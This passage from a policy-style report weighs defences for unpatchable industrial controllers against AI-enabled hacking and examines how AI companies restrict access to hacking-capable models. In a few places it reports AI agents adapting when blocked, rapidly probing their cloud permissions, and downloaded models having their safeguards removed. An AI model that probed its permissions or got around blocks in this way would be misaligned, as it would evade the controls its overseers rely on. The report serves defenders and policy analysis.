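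| Block known attacks | Systems with known flaws | A firewall and regular new rules | A test copy of the attack gets through |
| Allow only necessary commands | All, especially insecure-by-design devices | Time from someone who knows the process | A command outside the limits gets through |
| Use a one-way link | All | Loss of remote control over that link | Any route back into the plant |
| Patch in memory | Systems waiting for a shutdown, and some with no fix | A spare controller and specialist skills | The patch is gone after a restart |
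| Run by hand | All | Staff, training and drills | Operators can't keep the process going in a drill |

Most of the evidence for these measures is survey results, expert opinion or claims by companies that sell the equipment. Very little of it comes from controlled tests.

### Removing direct access

Taking a device off the internet can be as simple as deleting a router rule that forwards outside traffic to it, or moving its mobile connection to a private network. This would have helped in the 2026 attacks on US water utilities. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that much of the affected equipment should not have been online, had a default password or none, and shared a network with other computers. An attacker on the internet can't send commands to a device that receives no internet traffic, though no study seems to have compared utilities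 that took their devices offline with those that did not.

Without remote access, someone may have to drive to a pumping station to check a reading. Owners who can't accept that can put remote access behind a gateway. It checks each person's identity, preferably with a second proof such as a code from a phone, and opens only the connections that person needs. Ampyx Cyber recommends putting all control systems behind one managed gateway, and notes that three governments gave roughly the same advice in 2026.

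Attackers often get in through remote access. Insane Cyber, summarising the 2025 SANS survey, reports that half of the incidents began with unauthorised external access, and that few organisations had advanced remote-access controls designed for OT. The survey can't show how many of those incidents a better remote-access gateway would have prevented.

The gateway should also have its own accounts. In the 2026 SANS survey, 31% of incidents involved compromised credentials shared between office and industrial systems (reported in Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*). If the gateway accepts office passwords, an intruder who steals one may not need to exploit a flaw.

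After scanning for exposed devices, an assessor can compare the gateway's log with the maintenance records. If the records show that a contractor adjusted a pump remotely and the log has no entry for it, there is a remote connection that bypasses the gateway.

### When the gateway itself has a flaw

Firewalls and remote-access gateways are software too, and attackers look for flaws in them because they face the internet. Hinton reports that 24% of the incidents in the 2026 survey involved an exploited firewall or other edge device, and that one campaign targeted at least 13,000 Fortinet devices. Mooney (2026), in *Industrial Ransomware Analysis for Q3 2026*, links industrial ransomware, which rose 11% that quarter, to flaws in edge devices. Routers have overtaken computers as the riskiest type of device in Forescout's (2026) ranking and account for about a third of the most critical flaws.

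These figures do not show that a plant would be safer without a gateway. Most plants have one, so attackers encounter it on their way in, and incident counts leave out the attacks that gateways stopped.

A gateway helps because its owner can patch it. Suppose attackers use four flaws in a gateway each year, and a fix is available when each attack campaign begins. If the owner installs every fix within three days, the gateway is vulnerable for at most 12 days a year. If patching takes 43 days, the median in Verizon's data, it could be vulnerable for 172 days. A controller that will never get a fix is vulnerable all year, so the gateway is a large improvement if its owner patches quickly, but a much smaller one otherwise. A gateway past its end of support no longer gets fixes, like the controllers behind it, which is why BOD 26-02 orders US agencies to remove such devices.

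Fast patching can't stop an attack that begins before the fix exists. While waiting for a fix, the owner can switch off the remote access gateway without stopping the pumps, but switching off the controller would stop them. The owner should therefore decide in advance who may disconnect the gateway and how staff will work without it.

A second barrier from a different maker also helps. If each barrier is vulnerable for 12 days a year, at independent times, both are vulnerable at once for about 0.4 days a year on average. The real benefit is smaller, because an intruder who gets past the first barrier can wait there until the second becomes vulnerable. Two products built on the same code may also be vulnerable at the same time.

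A gateway product that many sites share creates another danger. If 100 utilities each have a 2% yearly chance of a break-in through their gateway, an average of two will suffer one each year. If they all use different products, the break-ins are spread out and the other utilities can lend staff and equipment. If they all use the same product and a single flaw exposes everyone, the average is still two a year, but that could mean all 100 are hit together in one year out of 50. Each utility's risk is the same in both cases, but the difference matters greatly to a government planning emergency water supplies. AI increases this danger by letting attackers use a new flaw against many sites within hours.

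### Dividing the network

Network segmentation splits a network into parts and limits the traffic between them, so that an intruder who gets in through an infected email in the office can't go straight to a pump. *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities* (Lee, 2026) recommends going further with micro-segmentation, which puts each vulnerable device on a small private network that only approved machines can enter. This suits industrial equipment because a controller normally communicates with the same few computers.

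The equipment may be cheap, but someone has to find out which connections the plant depends on. If the new rules omit a computer that reads a tank level once a month, the staff may not notice until that reading is missing. Cisco's *The Segmentation Report 2026* (2026) mentions an earlier survey in which 79% of security professionals called segmentation a top priority, but only 33% had fully divided their networks at both the broad and the fine level. Cisco sells segmentation products, and its survey was not specific to industry.

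Forescout examined 47,700 network segments at 209 organisations, according to *OTネットワークのIT・IoT混在で横展開リスク* (三村, 2026). Only 13% of the segments with OT devices contained nothing else, and the figure for networked medical devices was 6%. Kovacs (2026) calls the OT-only segments isolated in the headline *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated*, but the count doesn't establish that, because an intruder may still be able to enter a segment that contains only controllers. A mixed segment may also include a control-room PC that belongs there. The 13% figure does show that most organisations have not clearly separated their industrial equipment from other devices.

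Claroty's *New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices* gives more obvious examples of poor separation. Across 45 million devices at 30,000 sites, the company found tens of thousands of consumer devices, including games consoles, entertainment devices and connected cars, on industrial, hospital and commercial networks. That is a tiny share of the total but could average one or more per site. Pogorelec (2026), in *Game consoles and Teslas are slipping past OT network segmentation*, also mentions Roku sticks, which connect televisions to streaming services. A console on a plant network is a useful warning sign for an assessor even if nobody attacks it, because it shows that staff can connect whatever they like.

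None of these counts measures whether an intruder could cross a boundary. Booz Allen's laboratory test comes closer, and Townsend reports that its AI agents adapted when something blocked them. Discussing Dragos' 2026 findings, the SANS Institute says the same intrusions were "slower, louder, and easier to manage" in well-structured networks, but this is expert opinion and the institute doesn't give figures for how much slower.

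Slowing an intruder down helps only if somebody notices. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that organisations in the 2026 SANS survey detected 41% of incidents within 24 hours. But 24 hours is 90 times as long as the 16 minutes the Booz Allen agents took to reach the control network. Today's agents are conspicuous, though. Ampyx Cyber cites a case from Google's security researchers in which an agent made 27 checks of its cloud permissions in 23 seconds. A boundary that forces an agent to try many routes gives the plant more of these signals to detect, provided that someone is monitoring at night.

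The best check for a single plant is a penetration test, in which specialists with the owner's permission try to get from the office network to the control network. They should stop at a spare controller or a harmless test device. The owner should also look for temporary firewall rules left in place after a repair.

### Filtering attacks and commands

A filter in front of the controller reads each message and drops the ones its rules forbid. Security companies call this virtual patching when the rules describe attacks on a known flaw. Lee recommends a firewall directly in front of the vulnerable device, with an intrusion prevention system that compares traffic with descriptions of known attacks. Installing a rule doesn't require restarting the controller, so a plant can do it months before its next shutdown.

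Lee works for Cisco, which sells such firewalls, and gives no test results. Nozomi Networks, which sells security products for industrial networks, also recommends virtual patching in *Zero-Days at AI Speed* but doesn't say how many attacks it stops. Buyers can test the filter themselves by sending a spare controller the published exploit, several altered versions of it, and then a day of normal traffic. They should record how many attacks the filter stopped, how many valid commands it dropped, and how much delay it added.

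Even a very low error rate can matter. If a plant sends ten commands a second and the filter wrongly drops one in a million, it will drop about six valid commands a week. Operators who fear this may set the filter to raise alarms without blocking anything, so an assessor should check which setting is in use.

Rules for known attacks also have to arrive in time. Nozomi cites a test in which an AI model produced working exploits for 18 of 21 Windows kernel flaws within hours. A rule that arrives the next day would be too late to stop the first attacks, and no supplier can write a rule for a flaw it doesn't know about. Nozomi acknowledges this limit and is developing AI that judges what a program does instead of matching it to a list, but publishes no figures for how often that works.

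For unknown flaws, a better approach is to list what the process needs and block everything else. The rules for a pump controller might be:

- the control-room computer may read any value;
- it may set the pump speed to between 300 and 900;
- nobody may transfer files or load a new program, except during planned maintenance.

Such rules can stop an attack even if the defenders don't know about the flaw. Forescout's exploit for the WAGO controller used a flaw in the file-transfer software, so blocking file transfers should stop it. The rules also give an insecure-by-design controller part of the protection it lacks, because the filter checks the sender and the command.

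However, they can't stop an attack hidden in a permitted message, such as one that exploits a mistake in the code that reads the pump speed. An intruder who controls the control-room computer could also switch the pump between 300 and 900 every few seconds, which might damage it even though each command is allowed. Limiting how often the speed may change would help. The filter also can't read commands sent over an encrypted protocol unless it has the key.

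Whoever writes the rules must understand the process, including how it starts, stops and behaves in an emergency, because a rule that blocked an emergency stop would be worse than no rule.

### One-way links

A data diode is a link whose hardware can send data in only one direction. A plant can use one to send readings to the office without letting commands come back over the same link. Unlike a firewall, it doesn't depend on software to enforce the direction, so a software flaw can't reverse the flow.

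Operators can't control or update a plant remotely over a link that runs through a data diode. Many programs also need a reply to each message, and they require extra software on both sides of the diode to work without one. A diode therefore suits a site that only needs to report its readings, but not an unstaffed pumping station that has to be operated remotely.

Lee warns that staff and contractors find ways around both diodes and air gaps, which are complete separations from other networks. For example, a temporary wireless link for a repair can become permanent. This warning is expert opinion, without a count of how often it happens. An assessor can easily check a site by looking for modems and wireless equipment inside the protected area and asking how the last software update got there. If it arrived on a USB stick, the next stick could bring in malware.

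### Patching a controller while it runs

In-memory patching, which 0patch uses to fix Windows without a restart, could spare a plant the wait for a shutdown. Rajput, Doumanidis and Maniatakos (2022), in *ICSPatch*, tested this on PLCs. Earlier research tools had patched the firmware or operating system of small devices, but ICSPatch repairs the control program, the instructions that decide when to open a valve or start a pump. It works like this:

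1. An engineer loads a copy of the control program onto a spare controller and finds an input that triggers the flaw.
2. ICSPatch copies the spare controller's memory and runs the program in a simulation. It traces the harmful value back to the place where the control program passes it on.
3. It builds a small patch, such as a check that a value is not too large, and runs the simulation again to see whether the patch does anything dangerous.
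4. It writes the patch into unused memory on the working controller, then changes one instruction so that the program runs the patch before continuing.

Rajput and colleagues wrote 24 flawed control programs for the experiment, covering aircraft, chemical plants, power grids and other uses. They ran the programs on two WAGO controllers, and ICSPatch found and patched the flaw in all 24. It also found the flaws in 20 programs from earlier research.

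Installing a patch took between 223 and 332 milliseconds, and the critical change of one instruction took less than half a microsecond. The patched programs took 0.05 to 17.4 microseconds longer for each cycle, in which a controller reads its sensors, calculates and sets its outputs. Cycles typically last from a few milliseconds to a few seconds, so even the largest delay would add only about 0.3% to a five-millisecond cycle. When the team attacked a controller connected to a simulated desalination plant, the unpatched controller crashed and the plant's output of fresh water fell sharply, but with the patch installed production continued as normal.

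The experiment shows that a controller can keep working during a patch, but ICSPatch is a long way from general use. It is designed for single-core controllers that run CODESYS. It recognises only certain types of flaw and repairs only the first instance. For memory errors, an engineer has to supply the correct limit. The patch isn't guaranteed to be right, so engineers still have to test it on the spare controller. A restart would presumably remove the patch, because it exists only in memory, so someone has to correct the stored program at the next shutdown.

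ICSPatch also needs full administrator access to the working controller over the network, and the plant has to protect that access from intruders. The experiment excluded attackers who can change the control program, because they could remove the patch. An insecure-by-design controller may let anyone who can send it messages change that program, so ICSPatch would help least on controllers with the weakest other protection.

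### Running the plant by hand

If every barrier fails, operators may still be able to open valves and start pumps from local panels. This protects the public even if the attack uses a flaw nobody knew about. Manual operation requires enough trained people, working manual controls, and readings that don't come from the compromised system.

Few organisations are confident that they could run their critical processes manually for long. The 2026 SANS survey asked 696 practitioners whether those processes could continue safely in manual mode for more than 48 hours without the central control system. Zorz reports that 15% said they were fully capable and 34% partially, while 40% did not know. These are the practitioners' own estimates, which SANS did not test.

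Two days may also be too short. Hinton reports that in 31% of ransomware incidents the affected facility or system was down for eight to 30 days, and in another 11% for one to three months. Not all of these outages stopped production, but a plant that can run by hand for only two days could have to shut down before its computers are restored.

Senior executives were much more optimistic in a separate SANS survey. All respondents expected production to continue if the office computers were fully compromised, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The practitioners were asked about losing the control system instead, so the two results don't directly conflict. But SANS does not say how many executives took part, and only 14% of them reported routine technical tests. Plant managers and frontline staff would have to operate the plant by hand, yet the executives' exercises required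 them to attend in only 58% of cases.

An assessor should ask when the plant last ran by hand, for how long, and who was on shift. In the practitioners' survey, 68% said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. A plan that worked in a daytime drill with the most experienced operator may fail on a holiday weekend.

### A small water utility: an invented example

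Suppose a utility has 40 controllers. Twenty-five of them either will never get a fix or will accept commands from any sender. Twelve of the 40 are at pumping stations and reachable from the internet, and the other 28 share a network with the office. The utility has $60,000 and one engineer, who can spend 40 days on security this year. These figures are invented.

Replacing the 25 controllers would cost $150,000 and take 75 days. A one-way link would stop the engineer from starting remote pumps at night, and nobody on the staff could use a tool like ICSPatch. The engineer chooses these measures instead:

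| Order | Measure | Cost | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move the 12 pumping stations to a private mobile network | $4,000 | 5 |
| 2 | Repair manual controls and hold two drills | $8,000 | 4 |
| 3 | Install one remote-access gateway and a spare | $14,000 | 7 |
| 4 | Separate the office from the plant | $16,000 | 12 |
| 5 | Limit commands to the chlorine and main pump controllers | $10,000 | 6 |
| 6 | Patch and check the gateway and firewalls all year | $4,000 | 6 |
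| | Total | $56,000 | 40 |

The engineer moves the pumping stations first because anyone on the internet can reach them, and does one station at a time so that a mistake affects only that station. The drills come before the remaining network changes because a mistake in those changes could cut the control room off from all the pumps at once. The command limits cover only the two controllers that could do most harm to customers. There are no days left to update the 15 controllers that could take patches, so the utility has made almost no progress in the number of controllers patched. The remaining $4,000 pays a contractor to patch the most important of the 15 at the next shutdown.

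Its risk has still fallen a great deal. The table shows the yearly chance that an intruder takes control of the plant. The figures for the office route use an assumed 8% chance that someone breaks into the office, with half of those intruders reaching the plant before the changes and 15% after. The last column shows the results if AI makes intruders four times as likely to get past the gateway and the new boundary.

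| Route | Before | After | After, with stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the internet | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Through the new gateway | None | 1% | 4% |
| Through the office | 4% | 1.2% | 4.8% |
| At least one of these | 13.6% | 3.2% | 9.5% |

The remaining 1% on the direct route allows for a forgotten modem. With stronger AI, much of the original risk returns, although the risk without the measures would have risen too. An intruder inside the plant network could still command most of the 25 unpatchable controllers. The drills don't change any of these percentages, but if an attack succeeds, they could allow the operators to get through a difficult night without the town losing its water.

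The plan also depends on one engineer. If that engineer leaves, nobody will patch the gateway, and within months it could be the easiest way in.

### Operators without money or staff

Many small utilities could not afford even this plan. On 17 November 2026, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, which makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the US administration. The paper draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its recommendations cover basic security, the use of AI to defend industrial systems, and the ability to keep operating during a disruption.

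The IT Nerd (2026) reports that the coalition wants better funding for operators that lack resources, protection for equipment that can't be patched, and stronger requirements for manufacturers to design secure products. It also wants AI developers to work more closely with government and operators. In October, the coalition had asked CISA to set binding rules for federal agencies' OT, which BOD 26-02 leaves out. Such rules would cover building systems in more than 8,000 federal properties, but they would not apply to town water systems.

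John Strand, who owns the security company Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that the recommendations are good advice that operators needed 15 or 20 years ago. His main objection is that some old systems can't be separated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems, and that policymakers underestimate how hard this is. The objection is stronger against dividing a network that has grown for decades than against taking a controller off the public internet, because the industrial process rarely needs that connection.

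A utility with one engineer would benefit more from someone to look after its equipment than from money to buy more. Several utilities could share a specialist, or a state could run one remote-access gateway for all of them. A shared gateway would probably get patches sooner than 50 separate ones, but a flaw in it could expose 50 towns at once. Each utility would therefore still need to be able to disconnect from it and run by hand.

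## What access restrictions achieve and how long they hold

The small utility in the last example needs a year to carry out its plan, and the plan would lose much of its benefit if attackers got stronger AI. AI companies try to delay that with access restrictions, meaning any measures that limit who can use a model's hacking skills. They were using four kinds in late 2026.

| Restriction | Example | Main weakness |
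|---|---|---|
| Vet the users | Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes for security professionals | Defenders outside the programme get less help |
| Refuse dangerous requests | Claude Fable, the public version of the model behind Claude Mythos | An owner's request can look the same as an attacker's |
| Leave attack material out of training | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | General programming skill also helps with hacking |
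| Withhold a model or a finding | Claude Mythos Preview, and the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 | Somebody else may develop or discover the same thing |

The companies decide who gets access, and the US government plays a smaller part. Anthropic was already discussing Mythos Preview's hacking abilities with US officials when it announced the model in April. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces* reports that Anthropic deployed the successor, Mythos 5, in collaboration with the government. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a voluntary White House review covers certain closed models but reportedly not open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The government therefore has the most influence over models that their developers already restrict.

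### Who gets in

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. None of the 11 is a hospital, a water utility or a specialist maker of industrial controllers. The announcement didn't list the other organisations, so some of them may be.

Since June, Anthropic has also offered two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is open to the public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos is for approved users. On 6 October, the company expanded its Cyber Verification Program, through which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. All three include Anthropic's most capable models, with filters that block fewer requests. Members of Project Glasswing moved to a level called Specialized Access.

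OpenAI admitted more people from the start. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's, and *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to expand its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. The table gives OpenAI's terms as of late November. "Fewer refusals" means the model helps with some security tasks it would normally decline.

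| | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can get it | Anyone | Individuals and organisations | Approved businesses |
| GPT-6 Sol | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, the flagship | Normal safeguards | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber, its successor | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

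Members may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Among other things, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity in general. A large software maker can meet that last criterion more easily than a town's water department.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to publish a full list of members. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026), published on Socket's website, lists four security companies in OpenAI's first group: Socket itself, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits. The known names suggest that software and security companies got in first, but they don't show how many hospitals or utilities applied, or how many Anthropic and OpenAI rejected.

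### Refusals in public models

Filters on a public model have to screen each request with little information about who sent it. When Fable 5 launched in June, its automatic filters checked for requests about hacking and some other dangerous subjects. According to VKTR, Fable passed flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes people who use Fable for spreadsheets and essays, so the rate must be much higher for an engineer who spends the day looking for flaws in a pump's firmware.

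OpenAI made a similar compromise in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company rated its Astra model's hacking ability "critical" but still planned to release the model broadly, with its strongest hacking abilities limited at first to trusted testers.

Refusals and monitoring work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. Once people can download a model, they can get around its safeguards (NIST, 2026), and the developer can't take the model back.

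### Leaving attack material out of training

Moonshot, a Chinese company, releases its models for download, so it tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills during training. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

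The removal doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%. But the model still beat its predecessor by 48 points, more than four-fifths of the 57.5-point lead it would otherwise have had. A likely reason is that hacking depends heavily on general skill with software. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's abilities to its strength in coding and reasoning, and a model that can repair a program can often work out how to break it.

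AISI has since tested the filtered model on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the model matched Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June, although neither completed the hardest range.

Filtering might achieve more for industrial equipment. Thousands of public documents explain how to attack Windows, but far fewer explain how to attack a particular substation controller, so it would be harder for a model to make up for any that were filtered out. Moonshot's score can't settle this, because it doesn't separate industrial targets from ordinary ones.

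### How far behind open models are

A restriction on one company's model lasts only until attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Its scale combines results from several cybersecurity tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the figures:

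| Model | Release | Score | Can anyone download it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 | No |
| GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai | August 2026 | 160 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Later in 2026 | 171 | No |

GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at the time, scored between OpenAI's models from March and April, six to seven months before Epoch's mid-October estimate. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may mean little.

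Epoch counted back from October, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 in August. Measured between release dates, the lag was only four to five months. This figure better predicts when attackers will get a new skill, because they can use an open model from the day it comes out. It also agrees with AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared release dates in July and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

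If the pattern continues, a hacking skill first seen in a restricted model will appear in a downloadable one about four to seven months later. Mythos 5 fits this pattern, since Anthropic announced it in June and Moonshot released the weights of an equally capable model in November. Matching Mythos Preview took longer on Epoch's scale, where GLM-5.3 was still five points below it in October. But *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) had already concluded in September that GLM-5.3 was strong at building complete exploits by itself.

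A lag measured on average performance can be wrong for a particular skill. Open models might catch up at reading old firmware in three months, or take a year. The measurement also starts at a model's public release, so it leaves out the time when the skill existed only inside the company.

Five months is long enough to patch many office systems. If a vendor takes the usual 90 days to write a fix and a business takes the median 43 days to install it, nearly three weeks remain. But a plant that shuts down once a year would wait six months on average just for its next shutdown.

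### Whether Mythos found what other models could not

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in June that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without releasing the details behind them. If he is right, attackers could have made the same discoveries with models already on sale, and withholding Mythos Preview gained very little time.

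His post doesn't compare the models. Epoch's scores partly support him, since Mythos Preview was only three points ahead of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in the same month. But Mythos Preview was eight points ahead of GPT-5.4, and AISI counts the improvements in both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it has seen on its simulated networks. Mythos Preview was probably better than any available model when Anthropic announced it, but only for a short time.

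Part of the disagreement comes from treating finding a flaw in code and building a complete working exploit as the same task. Building the exploit is harder, and Anthropic's strongest claim was about exploits. Results also depend on how researchers set up the test, since a model that recognises a flaw when shown the right 50 lines might never find it among a million. A fair test would give each model the same complete program and budget, provide no hints, and count false alarms.

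### What attackers have done with open models

Many attackers already run their tools on cheap open models, as the NCSC reported in November. Such models can also do more than repeat old attacks. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open model GLM-5.3 access to fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working exploits for six recent releases for about $1,000 each. A web page using one of these exploits could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

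Restricting Mythos could not have prevented this, because the model used was open and Mozilla had published the fixes. Makers can prevent it by delivering each fix as soon as they publish it. The gap between publishing and delivering a fix is short for Firefox, but much longer for the industrial products for which news of a fix to Copy Fail took 160 days.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued as early as June that governments had given up on keeping these skills from attackers. He based this on a joint warning in which the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told organisations to get ready.

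Others doubt that the skills matter much to ordinary criminals yet. Sanabria (2026) points out in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that attackers can still get into many systems through flaws that are several years old, so they have little reason to look for new ones. He expects them to adopt AI quickly if it becomes good enough to run the whole attack.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, revisits his claim from earlier in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos for download in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month without much visible harm. A run of critical flaws in widely used software, which some people called "Black October", followed. By the end of that month he still largely held his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine"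 was the right word.

GLM-5.3 is a poor test of what would have happened in April. By August, Glasswing's partners and other software makers had spent over four months fixing flaws, which they could not have done if attackers had received the model on the same day. Victims can also take months to notice an intrusion. The quiet weeks after August are some evidence against a sudden catastrophe, but a successful head start would also explain them.

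### What restriction costs defenders

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, with hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Hospitals and water treatment plants would struggle to use the restricted models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* argues that the need for approval and a large budget has widened the gap between rich and poor defenders.

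Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after the free credits ran out. At those prices, a run of 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's early tests, would cost at least $2,500. Mythos 5 costs less than half as much. A manufacturer can easily afford such a run. A town utility might be able to afford one too, but it would also need someone who could tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and it has no source code to repair.

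Small utilities are therefore affected mostly indirectly, because they need the companies that make and maintain their equipment to have good tools. OpenAI forbids members to share their access with customers or build it into products for them. A consultant can still use Daybreak to test a utility's controllers with the utility's explicit permission, but a company wanting to sell 50 utilities an automatic checking service would have to seek access through a separate partner programme.

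Makers of old equipment may have the most to gain, because some have lost the engineers who understood the source code, or the code itself. Anthropic expected Glasswing's members to use Mythos Preview to test binaries, which is the kind of help a maker without source code needs. A manufacturer can apply to either company for access as a business. Nobody has published figures on how many do, and a firm that hasn't updated a product in ten years is unlikely to be among the first.

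Defenders can turn to an open model when a closed one refuses to help. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has used GLM-5.2 to defend itself. Fasano and colleagues also accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. A plant can also keep using an open model whatever the developer decides. Anthropic at one point suspended access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which would have left any customer that relied on them waiting.

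People without access also get some of the benefit. Gooding notes that OSS Scanner, the free service that curl tried, uses Mythos. A controller's owner benefits if the controller contains code from a project the service has scanned and if the maker passes on the fix.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

Companies can also withhold a discovery. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they affect every product that relies on it, even those programmed correctly.

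The companies did not name the algorithms. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods and the exact dates of discovery secret, and consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

*Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that three federal bodies issued a joint notice on 2 December finding no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency, published its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both assessments can be true if an attack is possible but still difficult, or if it affects information that must stay secret for decades.

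Anthropic had instead published the details of an earlier discovery. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publication did no harm and let other researchers check the details.

The remedy for the December weaknesses is to move to the post-quantum standards published by NIST. Cryptographers designed these standards to withstand quantum computers, using different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years to move, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

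Secrecy gives other organisations time to do the same, but outsiders can't tell how much. The four-to-seven-month lag comes from tests of released models on hacking tasks, so it may not apply to these discoveries, which came from unreleased models working on mathematics. Without the dates, outsiders also can't tell how much of the head start has already gone. The companies warn that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and rivals now know from the announcement that there is something to find.

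Keeping the algorithms secret also harms owners of old equipment. A hospital with 3,000 devices can't replace the affected ones first if it doesn't know which they are. Bloomingbit, citing the Financial Times, reports in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common encryption standard, but many others could still be affected.

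### Devices that cannot change their cryptography

The most exposed equipment, such as a controller that accepts plain Modbus commands from anyone, doesn't use cryptography, so breaking cryptography gives an intruder no new power over it. The gateway in front of the controller does use cryptography, but the gateway's maker can usually send an update.

The difficulty is with devices modern enough to check the maker's signature on new firmware but unable to change how they check it. Some have the checking method fixed in a chip. Others have too little memory for the newer, longer signatures, or their maker has gone out of business. Neither company has said that the withheld weaknesses affect signatures, but if they do, an attacker who worked them out could forge an update that such a device would accept as genuine, and so replace its software.

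The delay helps these devices only if their owners use it. A plant that replaces its equipment at an even rate over 15 years would have replaced about 4% of it by the end of June 2027, when Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have moved their own systems. Much sooner, the plant could put post-quantum gateways at both ends of a connection and carry the old device's messages inside the new encryption. It could also block firmware transfers except during planned maintenance, as with other flaws that have no fix. Neither measure would stop an intruder already on the device's side of the gateway.

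Delay does not protect encrypted traffic that an attacker has already recorded, because the attacker can read it once a weakness in the encryption becomes known. This matters more for a patient's diagnosis, which may stay sensitive for life, than for old readings of a pump's speed.

Equipment bought now will still be in use when the methods become public. Before buying, a customer can ask the manufacturer whether an ordinary update can replace the algorithm that checks firmware signatures, and whether the device has enough memory for a post-quantum replacement.

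## Judging whether unpatchable systems make restriction unavoidable

Old equipment that nobody can patch is a common reason for wanting to restrict AI models with strong hacking skills. In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. Many important systems will stay unpatched for years.
2. AI lets more attackers use the flaws in them.
3. Nothing else protects these systems well enough.
4. Restricting access to the models keeps the capability from those attackers for long enough.

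Restriction is therefore unavoidable. This conclusion depends heavily on what counts as enough protection and enough time. A firewall that is good enough against criminals this year may not be next year, and five months is long enough to disconnect a pump from the internet but not to replace every pump in a city.

### The case for nonproliferation

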